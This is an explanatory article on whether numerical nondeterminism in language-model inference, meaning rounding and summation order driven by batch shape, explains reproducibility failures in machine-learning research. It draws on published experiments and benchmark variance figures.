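# Whether nondeterminism in machine-learning inference is a root cause of reproducibility failures in published research

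## What reproducibility means, and why the same sum can come out differently

Reproducibility is the ability of independent researchers to reach a study's conclusions by following the documentation its authors shared. Machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, has a poor record on it. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, report that only a third of researchers share their data, that fewer still share their code, and that repeat experiments often bear little resemblance to the originals. Proposed explanations include pressure to publish, mistakes in handling data, and nondeterminism, which means that a trained model can return different output for the same input even after its users have switched off every deliberate source of randomness. Nondeterminism starts with the way computers round numbers.

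Whether nondeterminism is a root cause of the reproducibility failures in published research depends partly on what "root cause" means, and people use the phrase to make at least three different claims.

The strongest version of the claim is that arithmetic explains most failed reproductions, and popular writing comes closest to making it. The blog post *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* has a section headed "The Root Cause". As evidence, the post multiplies the same matrices (grids of numbers) all at once and then piece by piece, and the results differ by up to 0.002. The demonstration is sound, but it covers only a multiplication, so it doesn't show how many papers fail for that reason.

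A more limited claim is that rounding explains failures in certain kinds of study, chiefly those that score a language model on a test and report a single run. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, later presented at the NeurIPS conference as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They warn that when nobody can reproduce a result exactly, it becomes hard to tell a better method from random variation. *LLM-42* (2026), a system for making language models give the same output for the same input, is designed around a similar distinction, that evaluation and auditing need exact repetition but creative work does not.

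The most modest claim is that rounding prevents exact repetition but has little effect on conclusions. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) come close to this view in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They tried to reproduce a set of highly cited AI papers, did not find computing infrastructure important for success, and wrote that "repeatability is not reproducibility". *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues that exact determinism is the wrong goal for language models because their variability is part of what makes them useful.

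Horace He, of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, opens *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) by calling reproducibility "a bedrock of scientific progress". Yuan and colleagues likewise present their findings as a problem for measuring progress in the field. Both works address the narrower question of why a large language model (LLM) gives different answers when the prompt and the usual settings stay the same, and neither is presented as a diagnosis of the reproducibility crisis at large.

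### Training, inference and greedy decoding

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training program sets them by repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the parameters to reduce those errors. Most training programs deliberately start from random parameters and shuffle the examples. Researchers can repeat these random choices by reusing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator.

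Inference means running the trained model to get output. (Statisticians use the same word for drawing conclusions from data.) The parameters no longer change, and the mathematics that leads from input to output involves no randomness.

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns those scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand rounds, and each token picked becomes part of the input to every later round.

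Usually the software draws the next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and researchers have commonly treated its output as fixed because it involves no intended randomness. Yuan and colleagues show how that expectation fails. In one run of a question, their model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers diverged at that word, and the model then continued from different text in each run. A small change in the probabilities can change the chosen token when the top two are nearly tied, but not when one is far ahead.

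### Why the order of a sum matters

The variation comes from floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for most numbers that are not integers. A floating-point number resembles scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines explain this with a toy format that keeps three significant digits. It holds 1230 exactly, as 1.23 × 10³, and 23.4 exactly, as 2.34 × 10¹. Their sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the computer keeps 1250 and drops the rest.

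School arithmetic allows a sum to run in any order. Once a computer rounds after every step, that rule breaks, and the standard illustration takes one line of code in each direction:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the upper line the computer first adds 0.1 to 10²⁰. The exact result has 22 significant digits, but an ordinary 64-bit number holds only about 16, so the result rounds back to 10²⁰ and subtracting 10²⁰ leaves zero. In the lower line the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1, so the result is 0.1. Each order gives the same answer every time. Thinking Machines also took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 10⁻¹⁰ and their negatives) and summed them after each of ten thousand shuffles. They got 102 different totals, none further from zero than about 10⁻¹⁶.

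Errors of that size would rarely matter, but language models seldom use 64-bit numbers. To save memory and time, engineers store and multiply their parameters in shorter formats, which round more coarsely.

| Format | Total bits | Bits for the significant digits | Gap between 1 and the next number up | What 1.00012 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 1.0 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 1.0 |
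| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 1.00012004 |

BF16 takes up the same space as FP16 but gives more of its bits to the exponent, so it covers a much wider range of magnitudes with less precision. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the effect by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, whose true total is 1.0043. BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.0078, and the midpoint of that gap is about 1.0039. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1.0 takes the total past the midpoint, so the answer rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1.0 first, the result is below the midpoint and rounds down to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1.0 again. In FP32 both orders give the same answer.

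Using more bits makes such disagreements smaller and rarer but does not eliminate them. Even in FP32, Yuan and colleagues got totals that differed in the last stored digit when they added 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders.

The order of addition varies because modern hardware adds in parallel. *OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a training run built for outside auditing, explains that a graphics processor may split one sum across thousands of lanes and combine the partial totals in a pattern specific to that hardware, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. The same high-level operation can also become different machine instructions on different chips, each with its own rounding. *OPEN-1B* therefore distinguishes determinism, the same result every time on one machine in one software environment, from bitwise reproducibility, the same result down to the last bit on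 different hardware. The "deterministic mode" in most machine-learning frameworks offers only determinism, so a scientist who reruns a colleague's code on another make of processor has no guarantee of getting the same result. On a company's shared servers, the order of addition can change from one minute to the next, mainly because it depends on the batch size, the number of requests the model processes together.

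### What counts as reproducing a study

When a model answers the same prompt in different words, it has not repeated its output exactly. But whether a study that used the model has failed to reproduce depends on the standard of reproducibility.

Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, supplied the most widely used terms for reproducibility in machine learning. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) explains them with a 1998 experiment in which Yann LeCun and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network on images of handwritten digits. The outcome is the label that the model gives to each test image. If a repeat yields exactly the same labels, the experiment is outcome reproducible. If some labels change but the same analysis (here, a comparison of error rates) still finds the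 same network significantly better, it is analysis reproducible. A still looser grade, interpretation reproducibility, covers cases where a different analysis supports the original conclusion.

Rounding affects these grades very unequally. A single flipped label breaks outcome reproducibility, but analysis reproducibility fails only if the flips add up to more than the margin behind the conclusion. The order of summation is therefore unlikely to overturn a large difference between two models, though it may overturn a difference of half a percentage point. Outcome failures are also hard to observe, because a repeat must be compared with the original labels. LeCun and colleagues did not publish theirs, and an earlier survey by Gundersen and a co-author found that only 4% of AI studies publish their outcomes.

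Other bodies define reproducibility differently. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society of computer scientists, asks that a different team obtain the paper's "main results", partly with materials from the original authors. The US National Academies ask for "consistent" computational results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Gundersen and colleagues object that neither body explains how to recognise main results or consistent ones. This omission matters particularly for rounding. If a paper reports an accuracy of 71.9% and a repeat gives 71.2%, readers will disagree about whether the results are consistent.

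All of these standards compare a repeat with an original, and the original can be wrong. Semmelrock and colleagues note that anyone who reruns the same code on the same data is more likely to get the same results, including any errors. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, address this problem in the 2022 preprint of *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. They call a finding reproducible if its code and data are available and the data is correctly analysed. They reject the narrower standard of computational reproducibility, which requires only that the original code and data give the published numbers, because a paper with a bug in its code would pass. They judge what counts as an error by the consensus of the machine-learning community, in its textbooks for example, and add their own arguments where needed.

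One of Kapoor and Narayanan's cases passes the standard of re-running but fails the other. In 2017 the political scientists Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood published a machine-learning model that predicts the onset of civil wars. They reported a score of 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analysis and got the same score. But the data contained information that the model would not have in real use, a fault known as data leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan removed it, the score fell to 0.75, below the 0.79 of an older and simpler statistical model that the newer one had seemed to beat easily.

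The dispute about root causes is therefore partly about words. If reproducing a study means getting identical output, nondeterminism causes failures almost by definition, but if it means that the analysis was correct, the civil war paper fails even if its arithmetic repeats exactly. Evidence can settle the intermediate question of how often rounding changes a result enough to overturn the conclusion researchers drew from it.

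### The counterfactual test

One way to sort reproducibility failures is to ask whether each would have vanished if the arithmetic had repeated exactly and nothing else had changed. The civil war model's failure would have remained, since repeatable arithmetic would have returned 0.91 on every machine. But if two laboratories run the same model on the same questions, with greedy decoding and the same software, and get different answers because their processors differ, repeatable arithmetic would have prevented the failure.

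Many failures are harder to classify because several causes can act together. Suppose a paper reports that one method beats another by a single percentage point, based on one run of each. A second team repeats the work with a new seed and different processors and finds the order reversed. Either change alone might have been enough to reverse it. If so, exact arithmetic would not remove the failure, because the seed would still differ, and the test would not count rounding as a cause even though rounding was sufficient to produce the reversal. If the second team had kept the original seed, the test would identify rounding as the cause. That would also be slightly misleading, because the conclusion rested on one run of each method and a one-point margin, and almost any disturbance would have reversed it. The test's results are therefore not shares of a total and need not add up to 100%.

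A passing verdict also doesn't show that a finding is true, because a lucky score will also repeat if the arithmetic repeats exactly. Gundersen and colleagues point out in their 2022 review that getting the same outcome on every run does not make a finding robust, and they want researchers to report how much results vary between runs.

When Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce highly cited AI papers, they logged 20 types of problem, including ambiguous descriptions, missing parameters and mismatched datasets. Rounding is not on the list, but this is only weak evidence that it caused no failures. A result that came out differently for numerical reasons would simply have counted as a failure, and the team names differences in hardware and software as sources of variation that are hard to control. The papers they tested also date from 2012 to 2016, before the large language models in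 which the problem has drawn most attention.

Counts of other causes have the same weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found 294 papers affected by leakage. They call the number a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews they drew on had examined the papers' text but not their code. Studies of rounding, on the other hand, cannot show how often it has spoiled a published result. Yuan and colleagues, for example, hold the model and the questions fixed and vary the machine, which is the right way to measure how large the effect can be.

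Gundersen and colleagues describe a reproduction by Di Nunzio and Minzoni that used the original article, code and data but differed from the published performance by almost two percentage points, with no systematic account of the reasons. Rounding is one of many possible causes of such a gap. The 2022 review lists 41 design choices that can lead to false conclusions, but not how often each one does. Only a few of them concern the arithmetic.

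The counterfactual test also misses an indirect effect. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) argues that a researcher who cannot repeat an experiment under controlled conditions cannot systematically isolate the cause of a discrepancy. Exact repetition helps researchers find other errors, because if they change one thing and run the experiment again, any difference in the output must come from that change. Without it, a team that gets 0.89 when trying to reproduce a published result of 0.91 needs many repeat runs before it can tell whether the difference comes from its code, its data or the order of its sums.

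## One prompt sent a thousand times to the same model

In September 2025 Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times to Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model whose parameters anyone can download. They set the temperature to zero, which in theory should make every response identical, and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

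All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in the sentence that gives Feynman's date and place of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". Those 8 texts account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so at least 72 came from "Queens" texts that diverged later.

### Why the same request meets different arithmetic

Graphics processors usually give exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices of random BF16 numbers a thousand times on one processor, and every digit of the result matched every time. A language model's forward pass, which is one run of the input through all the model's layers, is also repeatable. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests, it computes exactly the same output. A person who sends one request repeatedly can still get different answers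 because the other requests on the server change.

A server processes many requests together because a graphics processor is most efficient on large blocks of numbers. New requests join the batch as they arrive and finished ones leave it, so the batch size varies with traffic. The person who sent the request cannot see or control that traffic.

Batch size affects the order in which kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the processor, add numbers. Suppose a kernel has to add up each row of a table, and a larger batch means more rows. With plenty of rows, each of the processor's cores can add whole rows from one end to the other. With only a few, most cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each row into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores and combines the partial totals. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

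Matrix multiplication and attention (the operation that lets a model draw on earlier parts of its text) involve the same choice, and matrix kernels may also switch to different machine instructions when the batch is small. Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect with two matrices of evenly spaced numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. They multiplied the first row of one matrix by the whole of the other, then multiplied the two full matrices and took the first row of the result. The answers are mathematically the same, but they differed by as much as 1,669.25. That difference is the same every time on the same processor and software.

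The example exaggerates the size of the problem. The entries in the answer reach about 1.7 million, and each is the sum of 4,096 products, many of them in the hundreds of thousands. These products largely cancel out, but their rounding errors remain. The example still shows that batch size can change a result even on a processor that gives identical results when it repeats the same computation. Thinking Machines add that servers running on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

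### Thread order or batch size

In the older explanation, nondeterminism comes from parallel threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time. If a hundred cores all add their numbers to one shared total, the hardware may add the numbers in whatever order the cores finish, and that order can change from run to run. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, describing the order of summation as a permutation "determined by thread scheduling".

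NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors in these experiments, does offer a fast summation mode in one of its software libraries that uses shared totals of this kind, and that mode's results vary slightly between runs. By default, however, the library combines partial totals in a fixed tree, so the result is bit-for-bit identical whichever thread finishes first. The dispute is about which kind of summation language models use. Thinking Machines says that a typical forward pass contains no shared totals, and *LLM-42*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, says the same of the kernels in that pass.

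If thread timing were responsible for the variation, a request running alone on an idle machine would still give varying results, because its threads would still race each other. If batch size is responsible, a request running alone should give the same result every time unless the dimensions of the matrices passed to the kernels change.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text through a model twice alone and then once inside a batch. The two solo runs always gave the same most probable next token. With a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 changed the most probable token at 62 of 32,640 positions. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which would be unlikely if thread timing were the cause but expected if the kernel adds in the same pattern for all three sizes. In another test,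 batching made no difference to texts of 512 tokens at any size tried. For texts of 384 tokens, it made a difference in batches of 8 and 16 but not 32.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports a stricter version of the solo test. The researchers gave models 80 multi-step tasks that required software tools, sending one request at a time with greedy decoding. They tested ten configurations, covering two serving programs and several levels of numerical precision. When they switched off prefix caching, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, although thread timing should have disturbed at least some of them.

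Prefix caching stores a model's intermediate results for the opening part of a prompt and reuses them when a later request begins the same way. Turning it on changed the outputs, even with only one request at a time. For one 7-billion-parameter model, 37.4% of tasks went differently than without caching when the parameters were 16-bit, and 82.5% did when they were compressed to 4 bits. Batch size stayed the same, so it cannot explain these differences. Caching changes how many tokens the model computes in one forward pass, and therefore the shape of the computation. The shape is what matters, and batch size is one of several things that determine it. On a busy shared server, batch size is probably the most important of these, and Thinking Machines name it as the primary reason that nearly all hosted models vary.

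If batch shape causes the variation, holding it fixed should remove it, even though the threads still finish in an unpredictable order. *CoRun* (2026) presents a serving method that pads every batch to a standard shape, and tests it by running 32 prompts on each of three models, first individually and then in a batch of 32. All the tokens and their probabilities matched. Kernels that add in the same order at every batch size have a similar effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests of an 8-billion-parameter model under varying batches. Fifty trials of one prompt gave up to 18 distinct outputs with the normal kernels and always one with the modified kernels.

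Yang, In and Zhang (2025) report the one contrary result. In *Batch-invariance*, a student seminar report, they tried an early version of the modified kernels on small models and still got between 2 and 632 distinct outputs from 1,000 identical requests. They used consumer graphics cards that the official version of the feature does not support, and they report no control in which each request ran alone. Their result is a good reason to doubt that the early version worked everywhere, but it is weak evidence about whether thread timing caused the differences.

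The evidence clearly favours shape over thread timing. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, calls the thread explanation incomplete. Some of its earlier proponents also seem to have changed their view. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which Yuan co-wrote, attributes differing outputs to the batch size and the number of processors. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues remain valid under either explanation, because they compared runs on different hardware and at different batch sizes, where the order of addition can differ in both cases.

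The correction matters because researchers cannot schedule a graphics processor's threads by hand, but on their own machines they can record the batch size, hold it fixed and switch off caching. They cannot do any of these things on a company's servers.

### How a rounding difference becomes a different text

Rounding can change the chosen token only when the top two are nearly tied, because it must shift the gap between their scores by more than the gap itself, in the second token's favor. In the test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, all 62 changes occurred at positions where the gap was below 0.05. Only 4.3% of positions had gaps that small, and the other 31,235 had no changes.

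Yuan and colleagues reported a near-tie between "know" and "have". The gap between the two words' scores, calculated as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, was about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the scores were in that range, moving one of them to the next number the format can hold would have been enough to account for the difference between runs.

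Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured these steps directly. The smallest shift they saw in the gap was 0.0625 in BF16, 0.0078 in FP16 and about 0.000001 in FP32, in line with each format's precision. Across 32,640 positions in each format, batching changed the most probable token 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32.

Many rounding differences never reach the scores. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) traced small disturbances through the layers of language models and found that the disturbances either grow rapidly or die out completely in the early layers.

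In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran ten questions from a general-knowledge test in BF16 alongside randomly chosen other questions, 50 times for each combination of four models, four types of processor and batch sizes from 2 to 16. They stopped comparing answers as soon as any run chose a different token, so that all the probabilities compared followed the same text. At each position, they recorded the difference between the highest and lowest probability of each of the ten most probable tokens over the 50 runs. The difference was under 0.01% for about 90% of the tokens and reached 5% for roughly 1%.

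The 90% figure makes the problem look smaller than it is. Most of the ten tokens at any position have probabilities close to zero, and greedy decoding would never pick them. Fu and colleagues found that the shifts were substantial for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 and negligible near 0 and 1. The scores themselves moved by similar amounts everywhere, so the pattern comes from the conversion of scores into probabilities. If only two tokens are in contention and the gap between their scores is g, the probability of the first is

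p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

and a small change d in the gap changes p by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.1, a token at 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, but a token at 99% moves by only 0.1.

Variation was much the same across the four models, the four processors, and a set of models ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models' answers vary more than others' mainly because those models more often have several plausible next tokens or write longer answers.

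The studies disagree about how batch size affects the size of the shifts. Fu and colleagues saw larger shifts in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues saw larger shifts in smaller ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a difference of only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. There may be no general trend if a kernel changes its pattern of addition only when the shape crosses certain thresholds. Fu and colleagues also saw variation among runs with the same number of prompts. Differences in prompt length may have changed the shape, but the experiment was not designed to separate that from other causes.

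Token changes are rare and come without warning. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared batched runs of five models with a repeatable reference run, counting only positions up to the first disagreement. The chosen token changed at 0.3% to 1.3% of these positions. In four of the models, the reference run's token was always among the batched run's three most probable. The internal values that each run stores for the text so far differed by a small, steady amount until the token changed, when the difference jumped to between 12 and 82 times its earlier level, depending on the model.

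Longer answers diverge more often because they contain more near-ties. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, a 200-token answer would stay unchanged 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer less than 1%. In the data from Chu and colleagues, errors did not build up from one token to the next, whereas Yuan and colleagues say that small errors accumulate as a model writes.

Once two runs differ in a token, they continue from different texts. *LLM-42*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, measured this effect. The researchers generated 512-token answers to 350 requests one at a time, then repeated the requests under realistic traffic. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched throughout. But after the first difference, another usually followed almost immediately. Because the comparison is token by token, a text that makes the same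 point one word later counts as a mismatch, so the figures overstate how much the meaning changed.

### Whether anything failed to reproduce

When Thinking Machines reran the Feynman prompt with kernels that add numbers in the same order at any batch size, all thousand texts were identical. So by the counterfactual test, rounding fully explains the differences among the 80 texts.

It is harder to say what failed. Queens is a borough of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. In Gundersen and colleagues' terms, the experiment was not outcome reproducible, but it included no analysis whose conclusion could have changed. Thinking Machines do not report whether any of the 80 texts factually contradicted another.

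Such a divergence could affect a published result if the scoring is sensitive to wording. If a test asked where Feynman was born and a program accepted only answers containing the word "Queens", it would mark up to 8 of the 1,000 answers wrong even though the model had made no mistake. Either a better marking scheme or exact arithmetic would fix this.

Nondeterminism is more serious on longer problems, because a changed token early in the working can lead to a different final answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* also tested models on school mathematics problems and found that caching turned some correct answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into correct ones, but detected no net change in accuracy. Over a long test, changes in both directions mostly cancel out, but not completely. If 40 answers on a 1,000-question test change between right and wrong, and each is equally likely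 to go either way, the score will typically move by about six questions (the square root of 40), or 0.6 percentage points, which is enough to erase a reported gain of half a point. On a 30-question test, four changed answers would typically move the score by two questions, or almost seven points.

Errors may not cancel when a model's output sets off further steps. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent whose database query selects records with the status "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. They are discussing random sampling, but a near-tie decided by rounding could have the same effect. If a researcher used such an agent to assemble a dataset, every later figure in the paper would depend on which query the agent wrote.

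Nondeterminism can also mislead studies of rare behaviour. A researcher who sent the Feynman prompt once and treated the answer as fixed would miss "New York City" 99.2% of the time. That is harmless for a birthplace, but it would matter if the rare answer were dangerous medical advice and the paper claimed that the model never gave it. If an answer comes up 8 times in 1,000, even a hundred independent attempts would miss it about 45% of the time. Attempts on a machine with little other traffic may not be independent, since they could all run at the same batch size and return the same text.

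## One benchmark run under twelve hardware and batch settings

Most published claims about language models rest on benchmark scores, so rounding matters to research mainly if it changes those scores. Yuan and colleagues tested this by giving the same models the same questions under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. They split each model across two or four NVIDIA graphics processors, either A100s or L40S, and set the batch size to 8, 16 or 32. They ran all twelve combinations in BF16, FP16 and FP32. Decoding was greedy, so in theory the twelve runs in each format should have given identical answers.

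The four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and had a limit of 32,768 output tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer more directly and had a limit of 2,048. The tests were AIME'24 (30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

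The table shows the standard deviation of the twelve accuracy scores in percentage points. The standard deviation measures how far a typical score lies from the average.

| Test and format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, BF16 | 9.15 | 1.71 | 4.60 | 1.92 |
| AIME'24, FP16 | 5.74 | 0 | 6.00 | 1.30 |
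| AIME'24, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, BF16 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| MATH500, FP16 | 1.12 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| MATH500, FP32 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

FP32 removed almost all the variation. Moving from BF16 to FP16 reduced it less reliably, and in two of the eight comparisons here slightly increased it. The reasoning models usually varied more than the other two. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to how often the two most probable tokens in a reasoning model's output are almost equally likely.

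The 9.15 in the top row has drawn the most attention. The abstract of the published version, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, describes it as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". The figure is a standard deviation, and the gap between the best and worst scores is wider. The 9.15 is also the largest of the 20 BF16 figures, one for each combination of model and test. The next largest is 4.60, and the other 18 are below 2.4.

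### Different text and different scores

The wording of the answers changed far more often than the scores did. When Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500 in BF16, over 90% of the questions got different text in at least one of the twelve settings. In FP32 the share was 2.2% according to the main text and 5.8% according to an appendix table, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The first difference came after about 65 tokens on average in BF16, 395 in FP16 and 1,826 in FP32. A standard deviation of 1.04 points on 500 questions is only about five questions, so most of the changed answers either were scored the same or had score changes that offset each other.

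Answer length varied too. For the same model on AIME'24, the standard deviation of the number of tokens in an answer, averaged over questions, was 9,190 in BF16, 5,990 in FP16 and zero in FP32. On MATH500 the figures were 2,774, 2,090 and 139. Yuan and colleagues see this as a threat to research on shortening models' reasoning, which reports average answer lengths. However, these figures are for single questions, and averaging over many questions removes much of the variation. If questions vary independently, a standard deviation of 9,190 tokens per question becomes about 1,700 for the average over 30 questions, and 2,774 becomes about 120 over 500.

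FP16 helps less than expected because long answers have so many chances to diverge. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran texts in batches, the typical shift in the gap between the top two tokens was 8 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16, as expected from FP16's three extra bits of precision. The shift in FP32 was about 870 times smaller than in FP16. With 13 more bits, it should have been 8,192 times smaller, but FP32 is fine enough to show small accumulated errors that the coarser formats round away.

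In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the top two tokens' scores at 2.6 million positions. They found that, for small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below x is roughly proportional to x. Reducing the noise tenfold therefore reduces the number of changed tokens about tenfold, but only exact repetition brings it to zero.

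For a rough estimate of the effect on a long answer, suppose the share of positions with a gap below x is 0.1x, which is within the range they measured. The median shift they measured between processor types in BF16 was 0.063. Only shifts that favour the second token can change the choice, so about 0.3% of tokens would change, and an answer of 5,000 tokens would almost certainly diverge. With an eighth of the noise, as in FP16, the first difference would usually come later, but the answer would still diverge about 86% of the time. With the median shift they measured for FP32, about 0.00002, it would diverge less than 1% of the time.

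On the hard programming problems, 24% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 30% of those from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B diverged even in FP32, although the scores changed by only about half a point. No FP32 answers diverged on AIME'24, but it has only 30 problems, and a larger set of equally long answers would probably have included some that did.

### How far apart two laboratories could land

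Each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.33 points, so a spread of 9.15 points is a little under three problems. Suppose two laboratories each run DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B once in BF16, on whatever hardware they have. If both scores vary around the same average with a standard deviation of s, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

s√2 = 9.15 × 1.414 ≈ 12.9 points,

or nearly four problems. If the scores follow a normal distribution, half of all such pairs of laboratories would differ by more than 8.7 points and one pair in twenty by more than 25.

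Yuan and colleagues list the individual scores for the six A100 settings. The table converts them to problems solved out of 30.

| Format | 2 GPUs, batch 8 | 2 GPUs, batch 16 | 2 GPUs, batch 32 | 4 GPUs, batch 8 | 4 GPUs, batch 16 | 4 GPUs, batch 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| FP32 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

In BF16, 12 of the 15 pairs of settings produce different scores, and the widest gap is five problems (36.7% versus 53.3%). A researcher who tested an old method in one setting and a new method in another could mistake such a gap for progress.

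Scores varied more on the L40S, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points against 5.4 on the A100. This doesn't establish that the L40S is less stable, because the probabilities of individual tokens varied slightly more on the A100. Yuan and colleagues point out that many shifts in probability change no token, and that a changed token may leave the final answer correct. With 30 problems, chance strongly affects which processor looks worse. The overall standard deviation of 9.15 is also a rough estimate, since it comes from twelve scores. Assuming normally distributed scores, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5 to 15.5.

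A test of 30 problems is also uncertain for a reason that has nothing to do with computers: a different 30 problems of the same difficulty would have produced a different score. The standard error for a model that solves a share p of n problems is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which for 13 out of 30 comes to 9.0 points, almost the same as the spread from rounding. On MATH500, where the model solves about 87% of the problems, the standard error is 1.5 points and the BF16 spread 1.04. Switching to FP32 removes the disagreement between laboratories that use the same 30 problems and does nothing about the uncertainty that comes from having only 30.

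Adding the two figures together would be wrong, because the formula treats every answer as a coin toss and so already includes luck on individual questions. The formula also gives a rough ceiling on the effect of rounding. If each change of setting tossed all 30 answers afresh and independently, the scores would vary by about 9 points. The true spread should be smaller, because the model presumably fails some problems and solves others in every setting. The measured spread is at the ceiling across all twelve settings and above it on the L40S alone, which suggests that chance inflated the headline figure. The A100's 5.4 points may be closer to what a laboratory should expect.

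By the counterfactual test, rounding accounts for the whole difference between the scores of 11 and 16, since the model, questions and software were the same. Exact repetition would make the laboratories agree without making their shared score any more accurate. Both would have scored 11 if they had reproduced the run on two A100s with a batch size of 32, and 16 if they had reproduced the run on four A100s with a batch size of 16.

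### Averaging many runs

Researchers can sample tokens at random instead of using greedy decoding, and average the scores of many runs. Yuan and colleagues tried this at a temperature of 0.7 on the six A100 settings. On AIME'24, they averaged 16 runs in each setting, then 64. The table gives the standard deviation of the six averages for each number of runs, in points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

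| Format | 16 runs per setting | 64 runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.72 | 0.37 |
| FP16 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| FP32 | 1.18 | 0.74 |

Averaging reduced the spread in every format. With 64 runs per setting, all 18 averages fell between 53.4% and 55.6%. Surprisingly, BF16, the least precise format, had the smallest spread, which Yuan and colleagues reasonably attribute to the small test and chance. Four times as many independent runs should halve the spread, but it fell by a factor of more than four in BF16 and by only a third in FP32. A standard deviation from six averages can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so these figures are not enough to rank the formats.

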